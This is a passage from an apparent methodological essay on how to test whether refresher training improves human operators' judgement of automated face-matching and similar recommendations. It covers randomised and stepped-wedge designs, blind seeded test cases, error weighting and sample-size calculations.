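A test at the end of the course is better, but it may be too easy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, examine the tests that firearms examiners take to show their competence. Error rates are usually 1% or less, and the head of the main testing company has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. In 2023, however, one test included three bullets from a gun similar to the one in question, and 19% of the answers wrongly matched them to the gun in question. If nearly everyone gets full marks, a test can't show whether a course improved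 anyone. Gains can also be brief. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which higher scores on security quizzes disappeared within four or five months, and one in which they lasted less than a month.

Incident counts measure real harm, but they leave out undiscovered errors. Known incidents, like airline accidents, are also usually too rare to show the effect of a course. A team that averages four known incidents a year has about a 24% chance of having two or fewer next year even if nothing changes, which would look as though training had at least halved the number. A good course might even raise the count for a while if staff became better at noticing old mistakes.

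### Who takes the course, and when

The organisers should assign operators at random to the refresher or to a course of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as data protection. Both groups then spend the same time away from their desks and get similar attention from management. The comparison group can take the refresher after the last test, so nobody has to miss it.

Comparing the refresher with an unrelated course does not show which part of the refresher worked. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, ran a phishing trial with 4,554 employees of one company. Training material helped, but a simple warning about the consequences of failing helped at least as much, and employees rarely read the material. An organisation with enough staff could give a third group a two-line reminder instead of a course. If the reminder worked as well as the refresher,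 it would save a lot of time.

The analysis should count everyone in their assigned group, even people who skipped the course. In the hospital trial, people completed less than 24% of the training sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful.

The organisers should also check whether the training does harm. In an earlier phishing trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the participants got a training page whenever they fell for a fake email. Of these, 801 clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half.

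Operators who sit together will talk about the course, so the organisers may prefer to assign whole teams rather than individuals. Employers that insist on training everyone can stagger the starting dates and compare teams that have taken the course with teams still waiting for it, which researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. *COmmuNity-engaged SimULation Training for Blood Pressure Control (CONSULT-BP)*, the plan for a trial with medical trainees, uses five randomly assigned starting dates a year because the training programmes wanted every trainee to take part.

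The order in which teams are trained should be random too. If managers choose it, they may send the keenest teams first, or the weakest. In *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) discuss a hospital trial whose investigators chose not to randomise the order of the wards, and point out that randomisation prevents this kind of bias and makes the allocation more transparent.

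Staggered trials have another weakness. More people are trained as time passes, so if the software also improves during the year, the course will seem to have worked. The analysis has to allow for such trends, but *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* (Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, 2017) reports that many published trials failed to do so. The schedule can also leave no untrained group for comparison. If four sets of teams start two months apart, the last set takes the course just as the first reaches its six-month test. To measure long-term effects, it is better to make the whole comparison group wait.

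### Cases with known answers

An organisation should mainly measure how operators handle test cases seeded into their normal work. Airports seed such cases through threat image projection, and a crime laboratory in Texas does the same with fingerprints.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center tests its analysts. The local police database holds the fingerprints of some laboratory employees under false names. Employees leave prints on a smooth surface, and the laboratory's quality staff submit the prints as evidence from invented burglaries and car thefts.

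Analysts spotted some early test cases because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing less neatly. One examiner correctly suspected that a gun was part of a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The quality staff also offered a gift card to anyone who identified a test case, charged $1 for a wrong guess, and used the analysts' reasons to improve later test cases. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 test cases and recognised 51, including only one of the 107 fingerprint comparisons. Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

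A face-matching team could use photographs of volunteers taken several years apart. It would need three kinds of case:

- **Correct match:** one photograph of the volunteer is in the database, and the system proposes it.
- **Wrong match:** the volunteer has no photograph in the database, so everyone the system proposes is the wrong person.
- **Missed match:** the volunteer's photograph is in the database, but the system fails to return it.

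Somebody outside the team must intercept the result of each test case, because the people proposed in a wrong match are real and could be investigated. Staff should know in advance that test cases exist and that the results won't affect their jobs, as employees did in the hospital trial.

The cases also have to be hard enough for an improvement to show. Houston's analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, which is reassuring but would leave no room for a course to improve their results. The organisers should try out cases on other staff first and choose some that a fair number get wrong.

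They must also decide beforehand how to score "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms*, a later report on Houston's programme, found no unsatisfactory results, but examiners had answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. A course could seem to reduce errors by making people less willing to give a definite answer. "Inconclusive" answers need separate counts for wrong and correct matches, because they may protect an innocent person when the match is wrong but lose a lead when it is correct.

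The organisation should test operators before the course, as a baseline, and again one week, three months and six months after it. Each operator should get new cases every time, in a random order, so that an easy set doesn't make one month look better than another. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, took similar precautions. It measured employees before any training and never sent anyone the same email template twice. It also split employees into 30 random groups, which made it harder for colleagues to warn each other.

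### When the test trains people

Test cases can improve performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, the students found 68.7% of the letters in ordinary trials and 74.4% when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained one. The gain was mainly for the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials, even when students got no feedback. Seeded false matches might therefore make operators better at catching false matches but no better at noticing missed matches.

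If working through the test cases improves both groups' performance, the course has less left to improve and will look less effective than it is. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring both groups in the same way, as unobtrusively as possible, and keeping the measure distinct from the training. Organisers who are seriously worried about this can skip the baseline test for a random half of each group and see whether the results change.

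The number of cases also matters. A quarter of the trials in Becker's experiment were extra ones, while Houston aims for about 5% of its casework. Even a small share can change how often operators see wrong recommendations. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, a passport reviewer who checks 60 lists a day gets about 12 wrong recommendations in ten working days. Adding ten seeded errors would nearly double that number.

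Operators should not learn their results until the trial is over, because feedback can change how much evidence they want before deciding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites a face-matching study in which people missed more of the rare mismatches only when they got feedback, probably because it taught them how rare mismatches were.

People who have just spent a day studying the system's mistakes may be quicker to guess that an odd case is a test, which can also distort the comparison. Both groups should be able to report such guesses, and the organisers should check whether the result holds without those cases.

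### Counting every error

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 2% of them are wrong. Before training, operators accept 50% of the wrong ones and reject 1% of the correct ones. After training, they accept 30% of the wrong ones but reject 2% of the correct ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 200) | 100 | 60 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 9,800) | 98 | 196 |
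| All errors | 198 | 256 |

A trial that tested only wrong recommendations would show a 40% fall in errors, even though total errors had risen by 29%. The system is right 49 times as often as it is wrong, so a rise of one percentage point in the error rate on correct recommendations outweighs a fall of 20 points on wrong ones.

The two kinds of error may not do equal harm. The course prevents 40 wrong acceptances and causes 98 wrong rejections, so it is worth having only if a wrong acceptance does more than 2.45 times as much harm as a wrong rejection (98 ÷ 40). If accepting a wrong match is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, total harm falls from 1,098 units to 796. If it is only twice as harmful, the total rises from 298 to 316. The organisation should decide how to weight the errors before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose weights that favour the course.

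A rise from 1% to 2% is hard to detect with seeded cases because each group needs about 2,300 correct recommendations, even if all the decisions are independent. It may be easier to have experts recheck every recommendation that operators reject in their ordinary work, without knowing which group rejected it. In this example, the experts would recheck 198 cases in 10,000 before training and 336 after it.

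### How many operators?

The number of operators depends on how large an improvement the organisation wants to be able to detect. Suppose that untrained operators accept 20% of the seeded wrong recommendations and the organisers hope to reduce this to 10%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. If each operator gets one seeded wrong recommendation, the number in each group is:

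*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and stand for the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

Assigning whole teams takes more people, because colleagues tend to resemble each other and each extra team member adds less information. If teams have 20 members and the correlation within a team is 0.05, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 380 per group. It may therefore be better to assign individuals and accept some talk between the two groups. Even if that talk lowered the comparison group's error rate from 20% to 18%, assigning individuals would take only about 290 people per group.

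More seeded cases per operator also reduce the number, though with diminishing returns, because a careless person tends to be careless repeatedly. With *m* cases each and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the number per group is:

196 × (1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.2) ÷ *m*

For whole teams, one adds *m* × 19 × 0.05 inside the outer brackets.

| Seeded wrong recommendations per operator | Operators per group, assigned individually | Operators per group, assigned in teams of 20 |
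|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 382 |
| 5 | 71 | 257 |
| 10 | 55 | 241 |
| 20 | 47 | 233 |

Testing people on five cases is much better than testing them on one, but 20 cases are hardly better than ten and are more likely to train people or make them suspicious. Extra cases help less when the organisation compares whole teams, because they don't reduce the differences between teams.

Many face-matching units are far too small for this. With 30 operators in each group and ten cases per operator, a trial could reliably detect a fall from 20% to about 7%, but would probably miss a fall to 12%. Several agencies that use the same system could run the trial together. A small agency that runs one alone should not take an unclear result as evidence that the course failed.

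### One refresher or several?

If operators take one course and three later tests, the trial shows how quickly the benefit fades but not whether repeating the course helps, which is what an organisation with a yearly refresher most needs to know.

Wang and Baiocchi deal with a similar problem in trials of decision-support systems. Besides the habituation effect, which is the difference that long use of a system makes, they define three effects at any given time:

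- **Global effect:** how people who have always had the system compare with people who have never had it.
- **Immediate effect:** how people using it for the first time compare with people who have never had it.
- **Skilling effect:** how people who have just lost it compare with people who have never had it.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects with a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some people always have the system, some never do, some start late and some stop early.

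The same design would work for refreshers, with a course in place of the system. Operators would attend two sessions three months apart, and each session would be either the refresher or an unrelated course. The last column gives invented results from a test one week after the second session.

| Group | First session | Second session | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unrelated | Unrelated | 20% |
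| Early only | Refresher | Unrelated | 17% |
| Late only | Unrelated | Refresher | 11% |
| Both | Refresher | Refresher | 10% |

In this example, a recent refresher cuts the error rate from 20% to 11%, while one taken three months earlier cuts it only to 17%. Taking both cuts it to 10%, just one point lower than the recent refresher alone. The organisation would have good reason to repeat the course, because the benefit wears off, but shouldn't expect the benefit to build up. A trial with four groups needs twice as many operators as one with two groups of the same size.

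These operators would all have used the matching system for years, so the results would apply to people with settled habits. New recruits might respond differently, so the organisation would have to test them separately.

Some refreshers could be on-screen reminders. If these are shown on a random half of cases instead of to a random half of people, the cases without reminders may be a poor comparison, because someone who sees a reminder on one case may check the next one more carefully too. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 52 randomised individual decisions.

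They calculate how far this can mislead when people gradually agree with a system more often. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, it advises on half the cases, and constant use would eventually raise agreement by 20 percentage points. Under their model, a long trial would understate the system's benefit by eight points, because people who see its advice only half the time develop only half the habit. The habit counts as a benefit because the system is usually right, even though people also accept more wrong advice.
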